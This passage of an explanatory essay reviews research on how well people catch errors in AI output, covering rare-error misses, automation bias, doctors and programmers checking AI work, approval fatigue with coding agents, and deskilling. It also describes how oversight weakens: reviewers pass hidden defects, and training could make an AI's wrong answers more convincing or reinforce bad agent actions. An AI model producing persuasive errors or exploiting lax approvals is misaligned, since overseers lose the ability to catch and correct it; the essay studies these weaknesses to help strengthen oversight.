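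Haste alone does not seem to explain the effect. People who answer "nothing there" almost every time may start to press the key automatically, and some laboratory misses do seem to be slips that people correct if they get the chance. But Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment that put a target in 98% of simulated bags. If people simply rush their most frequent answer, they should have answered "present" faster. They didn't speed up, but they did raise more false alarms, as expected with a looser criterion.

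Mind wandering more seriously challenges the idea that people look equally hard when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, people said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering alone explained the extra misses in the 10% group about as well as mind wandering combined with a direct effect of rarity.

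Dewis and colleagues' conclusion is more cautious than their title. They think rarity makes minds wander but also has some direct effect, partly because the statistical models with and without a direct effect fitted almost equally well.

It is also odd that the group with rare targets clearly reported more mind wandering only on displays that had a target. People can't know before searching whether a display has a target, so if rarity makes their minds wander, it should do so on both kinds of display. Perhaps finding a target makes people feel they were concentrating. The group with rare targets found a smaller share of them, so it would report more wandering on those displays even if both groups had been equally attentive. Misses would then be causing some of the reports of wandering. It still seems likely that inattention causes part of the prevalence effect, but this experiment probably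 overstates how much.

### Asking several people

Having several people check each case can make up for a low catch rate only if the employer combines their answers sensibly.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51% of those images. The miss rate was even higher when the majority view of seven students was used. When prevalence was less extreme, majorities did better than individuals.

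The reason is simple arithmetic. If each person has probability *q* of recognising a cancerous cell, and their judgements are independent, a majority of three recognises it with probability

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

Three people who judge independently and decide by majority vote catch more cancerous cells than one person alone if each catches more than half of them, and fewer if each catches less than half. If each catches 70%, the majority catches 78%, but if each catches 40%, the majority catches only 35%.

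Seven clerks who each catch 17% of errors, as in the last row of the table above, would together catch only about 2% if they voted independently and the majority decided. If the firm instead rechecked every entry that at least one of them had flagged, it would catch 73% of errors, with about 11 false alarms per thousand entries. Real reviewers would gain less, because they tend to overlook the same subtle errors. Having two people search together may not help at all. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists it among several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried without success.

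Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Of the images to be labelled, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in other images with known answers and told users whether they had judged those correctly. When 20% of these feedback images also showed cancerous cells, individuals missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine yes-or-no answers reduced the miss rate to 28%.

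The largest improvement came from asking for probabilities and then correcting them twice. The researchers first used the images with known answers to adjust each person's estimates, then averaged nine adjusted estimates for each image. These averages were systematically too low. In one example, images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous about three-quarters of the time, so treating everything under 50% as healthy misclassified most of them. When the researchers adjusted the averages as well, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with false alarms on only about 3% of healthy cells.

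Adjusting only the individual estimates backfired because people then missed around 60% of cancerous cells, and averaging nine of those estimates barely helped. The second adjustment worked because it corrected a bias that the whole group shared. The method needs cases with known answers. A hospital can get these from specialists, but an office checking AI output may have to create them. Using cancerous cells for half the feedback images, which is similar to planting errors, also reduced misses but produced more false alarms.

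### How the vigilance decrement differs

Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of vigilance during the Second World War, when radar and sonar operators were missing signals near the end of their watch. In an experiment he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a clock hand move in small, equal steps and reporting the occasional larger jump. Detection fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

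The prevalence effect depends on how often there is something to find, so it can affect a clerk who has just sat down. The vigilance decrement appears only after a person has been watching for a while. Mackworth's signals were also brief, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one, whereas an invoice or an X-ray stays on the screen until the person moves on.

The two may still share a cause. In most vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with detections and sensitivity hardly changes, as if people were gradually becoming stricter about what they report. They might be learning during the session how rare the signals are. Sensitivity tends to fall in tasks where events come at 24 or more a minute and people have to compare each one with something they remember. The clerk sees two invoices a minute and has the scan next to the entry, so her task is unlike those. A break might help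 if she is tired, but errors will be just as rare when she comes back.

### When the obvious errors go first

As an AI improves, its errors change in other ways besides becoming rarer. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. If a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, she catches 76 in total and misses 24.

A better AI makes only 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones. If the reviewer spots each kind as reliably as before, she catches about 10 of the 24 errors and misses about 14. Her catch rate has dropped from 76% to 43%, although her vigilance hasn't changed and fewer errors get through. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would wrongly conclude she had become careless.

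If a better AI only removes errors, a constant reviewer can't miss more of them than before. The reviewer can miss more if the AI also introduces new subtle errors. In this example, with 8 obvious errors left, the new AI would have to make more than 29 subtle errors, compared with the old one's 20, for more errors to get through. That could happen if training made wrong answers more convincing without making them right.

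The example also assumes that an improving AI first stops making the errors that are obvious to people. That is plausible for spelling mistakes or nonsensical answers, which developers notice and fix. But a task that is hard for an AI isn't always hard for a person. If an improvement removed obvious and subtle errors in equal proportion, the catch rate would stay at 76%, and if it mostly removed subtle ones, the rate would rise. Many of the mistakes that Kelly and colleagues found on simple questions would be easy to overlook, but that finding isn't a comparison of older and newer models or a measure of how many errors reviewers catch.

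*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) varied how visible an AI's mistakes were. Participants saw images of people near railway tracks, some of whom a simulated AI had failed to highlight. Some of the missed people were small, partly hidden or otherwise hard to see, and others were in plain sight. The visibility of the mistakes affected how highly participants rated the AI, but the experiments didn't test whether people would catch the mistakes while doing another job.

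Müller also cites earlier research in which people distrusted detection systems and underestimated their reliability after the systems failed on images that looked easy. If people reviewing AI output react the same way, obvious errors help by reminding them to check. People could overestimate the reliability of an AI that no longer makes obvious errors, and they would then check less while the remaining errors are harder to spot.

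An office's own records can help separate these explanations. If a reviewer has become stricter about what counts as an error, her false correction rate should fall along with her catch rate. If her criterion is the same but the errors have become harder to spot, her catch rate should fall while her false correction rate stays about the same. Less careful looking could produce either pattern. To distinguish less careful looking from harder errors, the office would need to show reviewers the same errors under both the old and the new AI, much as Evans and colleagues showed radiologists the same cancers in the clinic and in the review.

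## Doctors, programmers and office workers who review AI output

Few researchers have shown reviewers the same errors from both a more accurate and a less accurate version of current AI. Most recent studies compare people with and without AI help while keeping the AI's accuracy constant. They can show that an AI's mistakes mislead people, but not whether people check less as the AI improves.

Comparing people with and without AI also changes what a catch rate means. People working alone never see the AI's answer, so they can't catch its errors. Researchers can only count how often these people are right on the cases the AI gets wrong. If people with AI help do worse on those cases, they may have looked less carefully, or looked just as carefully and found the AI's answer convincing.

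### Experiments that vary the AI's accuracy

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students a chatbot adviser with a good or a bad record, then tested whether it could talk them out of a right answer. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. In the third of the paper's four experiments, some of them then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. For each student, the adviser was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it argued against an answer the student had got right and felt about 95% sure of.

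Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been right changed the minds of 67%, while the one that had always been wrong changed the minds of 21%. If we count every student who held firm as having caught an error, the catch rate was 33% with the accurate adviser and 79% with the inaccurate one.

This is good evidence that people can catch a smaller share of errors when an AI has a better record. The students deferred to an adviser that openly disagreed with them, which is automation bias. They had nothing to overlook, so the result isn't evidence that they were less vigilant. The better adviser also doesn't necessarily do more harm in total. When it was wrong, it misled about three times as large a share of students, so it would have to be wrong at least a third as often as the other adviser to mislead as many.

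Comparing an adviser that is always right with one that is always wrong is also unrealistic, but the first experiment included a third adviser that was right half the time. On the last question, which each student felt unsure about, the perfect adviser persuaded 95% of students, the half-right one 80% and the always-wrong one 61%. The gap between the perfect and half-right advisers could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

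When students got no feedback, the adviser's accuracy made no clear difference. In the third experiment, without feedback, the accurate adviser changed 38% of minds and the inaccurate one 48%. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when students saw the adviser fail. So an accurate AI may keep the trust people start with rather than earn more with each success, while an inaccurate one may lose trust only if people find out about its errors. Offices that discover mistakes months later, or never, are closer to the no-feedback condition.

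People may still be able to judge an AI's accuracy when they know the task well. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, describe an experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. They relied more on a much more accurate AI, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. People judge 80% to 90% of such pairs correctly under good conditions, so they can often tell when the AI is wrong. By contrast, Jones and colleagues' students got only about half of their questions right. In another face-matching experiment, by Fysh and Bindemann, people first completed a round with feedback in which the AI was always correct. Afterwards they relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong.

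Kokje and colleagues' own experiment varied only what people believed about the AI. Ninety-four people matched faces with advice that was right about 93% of the time. The screen gave the AI's accuracy as 95% for some pairs and 70% for others. With the lower figure, people did slightly better when the advice was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither difference is clear on its own, and only 14 of the 192 pairs came with wrong advice. The result is consistent with Bowden and colleagues' air traffic simulation, in which the reliability people expected mattered more than the reliability they experienced.

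In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested how the number of errors people see affects their willingness to use an AI. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five went wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

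Those bids differed by only 6 cents, less than they would have if people had taken the tool's record at face value. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25, a difference of 20 cents. People may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, which would lower every bid and shrink the gap somewhat. Still, the result resembles Holland and colleagues' finding that trust follows performance sluggishly. The result concerns whether people use a tool rather than how they check it, since someone could reasonably pay more for a better tool and examine its work just as closely.

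The data-labelling experiment with 2,784 people also varied the quality of the AI's suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The economic comparison predicts the effect of effort, since acting on a doubt is less worthwhile when it takes more work. A low correction rate therefore doesn't prove that people failed to notice the errors, because some may have seen them and decided that correcting them wasn't worth the effort.

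### People with an AI assistant and people without

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of people with and without AI help. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions like those someone overseeing an AI might face, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

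One form of help showed people up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees without help were right 36.7% of the time and committees with help 20.6%. The other form of help split each question into smaller ones, and Google's Gemini model answered most of them in advance. On questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's.

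The totals stayed level because people with help also made fewer mistakes where the AI was right. For every thousand questions, Shi and colleagues' percentages for Sonnet work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 questions | Committees without help | Committees with Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong, committee right | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right, committee wrong | 155 | 107 |
| Committee right in total | 625 | 617 |

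Help therefore lost 56 right answers and gained 48. Sonnet alone would have got 653 right. Whether this trade-off is bad depends on which mistakes matter more. Committees without help recognised 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for those with help. Committees with help were better at recognising safe plans, but letting a dangerous plan through is usually worse than holding up a harmless one.

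Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between conditions are observational and don't show what effect the help had. They determined when the AI was wrong using answers the models gave separately, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two sets of questions, the models could search the web for those separate answers but not when helping people. The researchers also deliberately chose questions that current models often get wrong, so the results may not carry over to an AI that is right 98% of the time.

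There is some evidence that the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% did not come from people switching off. In a test about lying models, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on the screen was right. In those cases, people who picked one of the listed answers chose the right one only 11% of the time, though picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. The screen listed the answers in random order and hid which one Sonnet preferred, so people must have been drawn to the wrong answer itself, or to the reason beside it, rather than just deferring to Sonnet's first choice. People also took much longer with some kinds of help without becoming consistently more accurate, which doesn't fit the idea that they had stopped trying.

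In a smaller study from May 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also compared people with and without help, but on questions where the AI had low confidence. The help consisted of the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On 122 questions, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with it, while the AI alone was right 37.7% of the time. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong.

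Xu and colleagues see the small, statistically insignificant gain on questions the AI got wrong as a sign of over-reliance. This interpretation is too strong, because people still did slightly better on those questions with help than without it. Over-reliance would explain why they didn't gain more, but so would the difficulty of the questions and the fact that the AI's reasoning about them was of little use. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have overruled the AI more successfully.

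### Doctors and other specialists

Specialists also follow wrong advice, although the size of the effect varies a great deal. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

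That experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, but no group started with a less reliable system, so it can't show whether the ten successes mattered. The figures also don't measure how much harm the advice did, because some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been hard to rate even without advice.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, recorded each person's answer before and after they saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from right advice as the group as a whole, but lost twice as much, 9.6 points, from wrong advice. On these figures, the AI would improve the group's accuracy if it was right more than about a quarter of the time, and the students' if it was right more than about 42% of the time.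 This calculation assumes that people respond to each piece of advice in the same way however accurate the AI is. According to the complacency argument, that assumption is wrong because people check the AI's advice less carefully as it becomes more accurate.

Unlike those two experiments, a study by Biro and colleagues resembles the ordinary work of reading through something an AI has written. They planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked doctors to review the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, for both false statements and omissions. This is a true catch rate, since the doctors saw the AI's output and could correct it. But the study measured it at only one level of accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught more errors from a system they knew to be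 worse.

The form of the AI's output can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for defects in video games with or without an AI that described each scene and gave a verdict. In cases where the AI's verdict was wrong, testers with AI were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for testers without it. But when the AI described the scene correctly and still reached the wrong verdict, testers with AI did better, at 51.7% against 37.0%. The accurate description apparently gave them enough information to reject the verdict.

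### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an output is right can pass it to someone else, but only if she admits she doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro reported five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit this. Each experiment compared people with and without AI. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's kit, because the AI got almost all of these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

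In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask one. In a replication, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. When the researchers also asked people how confident they felt, ratings averaged about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, although people with AI were right much less often.

Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the experiment that reminded them of this before every question, the results were:

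| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Right answers, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Right answers, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. Even so, they declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI. When the advice appeared automatically, money raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%. The stakes were small, and larger ones might have had a larger effect.

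Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots right about most things has good reason to expect a decent answer about a film. The researchers also found that some leading models often got the easier questions right. As with the flight simulator, a person who ends up wrong hasn't necessarily checked too little. The experiments do show that an available answer removes a warning sign. A colleague looking at a hundred answers knows where the gaps are if 36 are blank, but not if only six are blank and many others are confident mistakes.

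Marcoccia and colleagues also describe related experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether the AI's answers were correct. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

### Programmers who oversee coding agents

Programmers increasingly ask an AI agent to write and change code by itself, then decide whether to accept the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. One said he or she checked the system's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. These are self-reports, but they suggest that some users deliberately check less as an AI proves reliable.

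The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made it fail an automatic test. In the last two, it had a hidden defect but passed the test, which the instructions said covered only basic functions. The agent's accuracy was the same for everyone, so the experiment compares kinds of error, not levels of accuracy.

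Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without going through these stages.

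One task was to produce code that totals a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the total wasn't zero. In 23 tasks, people did only general checks like the first two. In five, the evidence of a defect was in front of them and they didn't realise what it meant.

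Very few people accepted the output without checking it. The largest loss came from people who checked the wrong thing. This is a different failure from not checking at all, and urging people to be more careful might not help much. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The second half of the session also shows why effort and catch rate should be measured separately. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. The share who checked beyond the required test stayed at about 92%, but the share who fixed the hidden defect rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks had become better targeted, which could be partly due to practice and partly due to discovering that the tasks contained traps.

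People who missed a defect were usually confident, giving a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 missed cases with a confidence rating. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved the defect. Tasks took 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they hadn't. But repairing a defect takes time, so the extra minutes are partly a result of finding it.

One result is weak evidence that vigilance can fade within minutes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive. However, participants who hadn't yet had a visible failure in that half of the session fixed 39% of hidden defects. If the failure made people alert and the alertness then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Only six people had a correct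 task in between, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%. The researchers adjusted for difficulty, but with so few people the adjustment can't remove much of its effect.

A hidden defect in every third task is also far more than most programmers would tolerate from an agent. If only one task in fifty had a defect, people would have less reason to look for defects and less practice at finding them, so 39% might be optimistic. But a programmer who knows a project well and will have to maintain the code has stronger reasons to read it than a laboratory volunteer does.

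### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often stop to ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that these requests cause what earlier writers called "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

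A person using an agent wants to finish her own work, but she is also supposed to judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. To do that, she has to follow its plan, its reasoning, the tools it uses and the changes it makes, which come faster than she can read. Developers mostly measure an agent's success by its speed and results, so they have little reason to design the agent's requests to her around what she needs to know. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right if it passes its tests.

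Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's point about lost practice to people who oversee agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent, careless approvals will reinforce its bad actions.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. The evidence for approval fatigue comes largely from users' own reports. A high approval rate would not prove it either, because if one request in 500 is harmful, a perfectly attentive person still approves the other 499. To find out whether people have stopped reading, a researcher would have to know which requests were harmful and count how many of them were refused. Much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite on declining skill concerns people who let an AI do their work, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise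 one. They raise the training loop as a possibility but have not observed it.

The paper also treats too little attention, too much material and too little skill as parts of one decline. These are separate problems, though they may feel the same to the person clicking "approve". Sending fewer requests might cure inattention, but it wouldn't help a programmer who reads the request carefully and doesn't understand it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, that kind of difficulty was more common than failing to check at all. But their participants did six tasks in one session, and fatigue from hundreds of requests a week could have quite different effects.

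### Losing skill and losing vigilance

A reviewer can miss an AI's error because she has lost vigilance and isn't looking properly, or because she has lost the skill to find it even when she tries. One way to tell which is to take the AI away. If she was only leaving the work to the AI, she should start looking again once she knows it is off, whereas lost skill takes time to return.

In medicine, the best-known evidence of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight adenomas on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those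 they did without it in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 procedures.

Too much trust in the AI's output can't directly explain the fall, because the AI was off during those colonoscopies. The doctors may have lost skill, though three months is a short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and so searched less actively even without it. Removing the AI for a day wouldn't distinguish such a lasting habit of lower vigilance from lost skill.

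The study compares different patients at different times, so something other than the AI may also have changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the AI helps doctors find adenomas as intended, this suggests that the patients had fewer of them or that working conditions had got worse. The study is a good reason to watch for a decline, but weak evidence of how large any decline is.

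Breast screening in Sweden provides much stronger evidence on a different question, whether doctors do better with AI than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the others, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, one radiologist read each mammogram, and a second read only those with the highest risk. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the amount of reading by 44%.

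The trial's totals don't show whether the radiologists stayed as vigilant as ever or relied on the AI and missed more of what it missed. The joint result is what matters to the women in the trial, and it improves even when each radiologist looks less carefully, if the AI finds enough cancers that two radiologists would have overlooked.

The Swedish and Polish results are compatible, because an AI could improve detection while it is running and still leave doctors worse at working without it. How much this loss of skill matters depends partly on how often the AI is unavailable. It also matters while the AI is running, because a radiologist must be able to recognise a tumour unaided to catch one that the AI has missed. Lost skill would therefore lower her catch rate even if she gave every image her full attention.

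People can also learn mistakes from an AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* studies this with invented diseases and tissue samples, so participants have no medical knowledge to forget. Someone who has learned a wrong rule from an AI's suggestions hasn't lost skill or vigilance in the usual sense. She looks at the sample closely, but she agrees with the AI because she is applying the wrong rule.

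## When a less accurate AI could give a better joint result

Suppose the accounts office can replace its invoice software with a more accurate version, but the manager has heard that people check a machine's work less carefully as it improves. Whether she should reject the upgrade depends mostly on how many of the old system's errors the clerk was catching.

### How far the catch rate has to fall

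Say the old AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong and the new one makes *k* times fewer errors. The clerk catches a share *c*₁ of the old AI's errors and *c*₂ of the new one's. Leaving false corrections aside for now, more errors get through with the new AI if

(*e*/*k*)(1 − *c*₂) > *e*(1 − *c*₁)

The *e* cancels, leaving *c*₂ < 1 − *k*(1 − *c*₁). Since a catch rate can't be negative, this is possible only if *c*₁ > 1 − 1/*k*.

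| Errors fall by a factor of | More can get through only if the clerk used to catch over | If she used to catch 70%, she must now catch under | If she used to catch 95%, she must now catch under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 62.5% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | impossible | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | impossible | 50% |

Halving the errors can therefore do harm only if people caught more than half of them before, and a tenfold cut can do harm only if they caught more than 90%. Many reviewers catch far fewer. Doctors caught at most a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, and programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. If an upgrade halved the errors in either job, fewer would get through even if the reviewers stopped looking.

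An upgrade from 75% to 85% accuracy cuts errors from 250 to 150 per thousand, so *k* is 1.67 and the threshold is 40%. A clerk who caught 70% of the old system's errors let 75 through, and she would let more through after the upgrade only if she caught less than half of the new system's errors. A ten-point gain from 89% to 99% cuts errors by a factor of 11 and raises the threshold to 91%. The paradox is therefore most plausible for small improvements to mediocre systems, which is the kind of comparison Dell'Acqua made.

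False corrections can shift the result either way. If the clerk spoils 4% of correct entries with both systems, she spoils 34 entries per thousand with the 85% system and 30 with the 75% one, because the 85% system produces more correct entries. But people who trust an AI more usually overrule it less. If she makes fewer false corrections with the 85% system, her catch rate has to drop further before the upgrade makes the joint result worse.

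### When the remaining errors cost more

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that 150 of the old system's 250 errors are serious and could each cause a loss of 100, while the other 100 are trivial and could each cause a loss of 5. If the upgrade removes only the trivial errors, it cuts errors by 40% but reduces the total possible loss only from 15,500 to 15,000.

The same formula works if *k* measures potential losses instead of errors. Here *k* is only 1.03, so the threshold is about 3%. Before the upgrade, a clerk who caught 70% of both kinds of error let through losses of 4,650. If she catches less than 69% of the serious errors after it, the firm is worse off, so almost any loss of vigilance outweighs the benefit of the upgrade.

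The average severity of an error has also risen, from 62 to 100, but that alone is no reason to reject the new system. The old system made the serious errors too, and the average rose because the new one no longer makes the trivial ones. It would be different if the new system made serious errors that the old one didn't.

### Studies in which the better aid added little

A trial with Boston's restaurant inspectors seems at first to favour weaker AI. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of predicting which restaurants would break health rules. One averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used Yelp data. Over eight weeks in 2016, inspectors received lists that mixed their own top choices with those of both algorithms.

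Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly had an average violation score of 6.8. The algorithms' choices scored about five points more, equivalent to one extra serious violation, such as inadequate refrigeration. The gains from the two algorithms were 5.03 and 4.88 points, so the sophisticated one had no detectable extra benefit. But the margin of error on the difference was about four points either way, so a large advantage is still possible.

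This trial doesn't test whether a better AI makes people careless. It compared the quality of two sets of recommendations, and one wasn't clearly better than the other. The inspectors also didn't defer too much. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that they visited 61% of their own top choices but only 31% and 32% of the two algorithms'. The city hadn't told them an algorithm was involved. The trial is a good reason to check that an expensive model is more accurate before paying for it.

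A less accurate AI can also be more useful if it gives better warning of its mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite work by Li and Steyvers showing that an AI with lower accuracy can improve a team's results if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. People then know which answers to question. In the formula, such an AI has a larger *e* but also a much higher *c*. The benefit comes from the more informative confidence, so a firm would do better still with an accurate AI whose confidence was just as informative.

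### Studies in which people did better with the better aid

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that people can catch a smaller share of an aid's errors and still do better overall. Students sorted shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. In the first experiment, students were less accurate when the better aid was wrong than when the worse aid was wrong. But on difficult shapes, their overall accuracy was about two percentage points higher with the better aid. In the second experiment, which mixed the conditions at random, the better aid clearly raised overall accuracy.

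The first experiment probably understates how often people followed the better aid's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students for scoring below 50% on difficult shapes when that aid was wrong. They took these scores as a sign that the students weren't engaging with the task, but those four may have been the most complacent. The weaker aid was also no better than a coin toss, which made it easier for the better aid to produce the better results.

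*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the American aviation regulator, collected 12 studies that measured people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. Six of them tested aids at two levels of reliability. The table shows the average benefit of each aid compared with having none, in standard deviations. Negative values mean the aid made performance worse.

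| Task | Less reliable aid | Benefit | More reliable aid | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating drones | 64% | −0.58 | 80% | −0.18 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | 0.07 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Driving | 71% | 1.07 | 96% | 1.69 |
| Identifying combatants | 75% | 0.75 | 88% | 1.59 |
| Visual search | 75% | 1.43 | 95% | 6.12 |
| Detecting signals | 95% | 0.47 | 98% | 0.81 |

People did better with the more reliable aid in all six comparisons. Some of these differences could easily be due to chance, and the aids sometimes differed in more than reliability. In air traffic control, for instance, one aid missed conflicts while the other raised false alarms. Still, if more reliable aids often led to worse joint results, people should have done worse with the more reliable aid in at least one of the six.

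People seem to check reliable aids less. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies in which people used an alarm system while doing a second task. The more trustworthy the alarms were, the more often people acted on them without checking, and the more trustworthy the system's silence was, the more often people relied on that too. The figures for how often people checked come from only two or three studies, though. Together with the table, they suggest that people put in less effort as an aid improves, but that the aid's improvement usually more than makes up for this.

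### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

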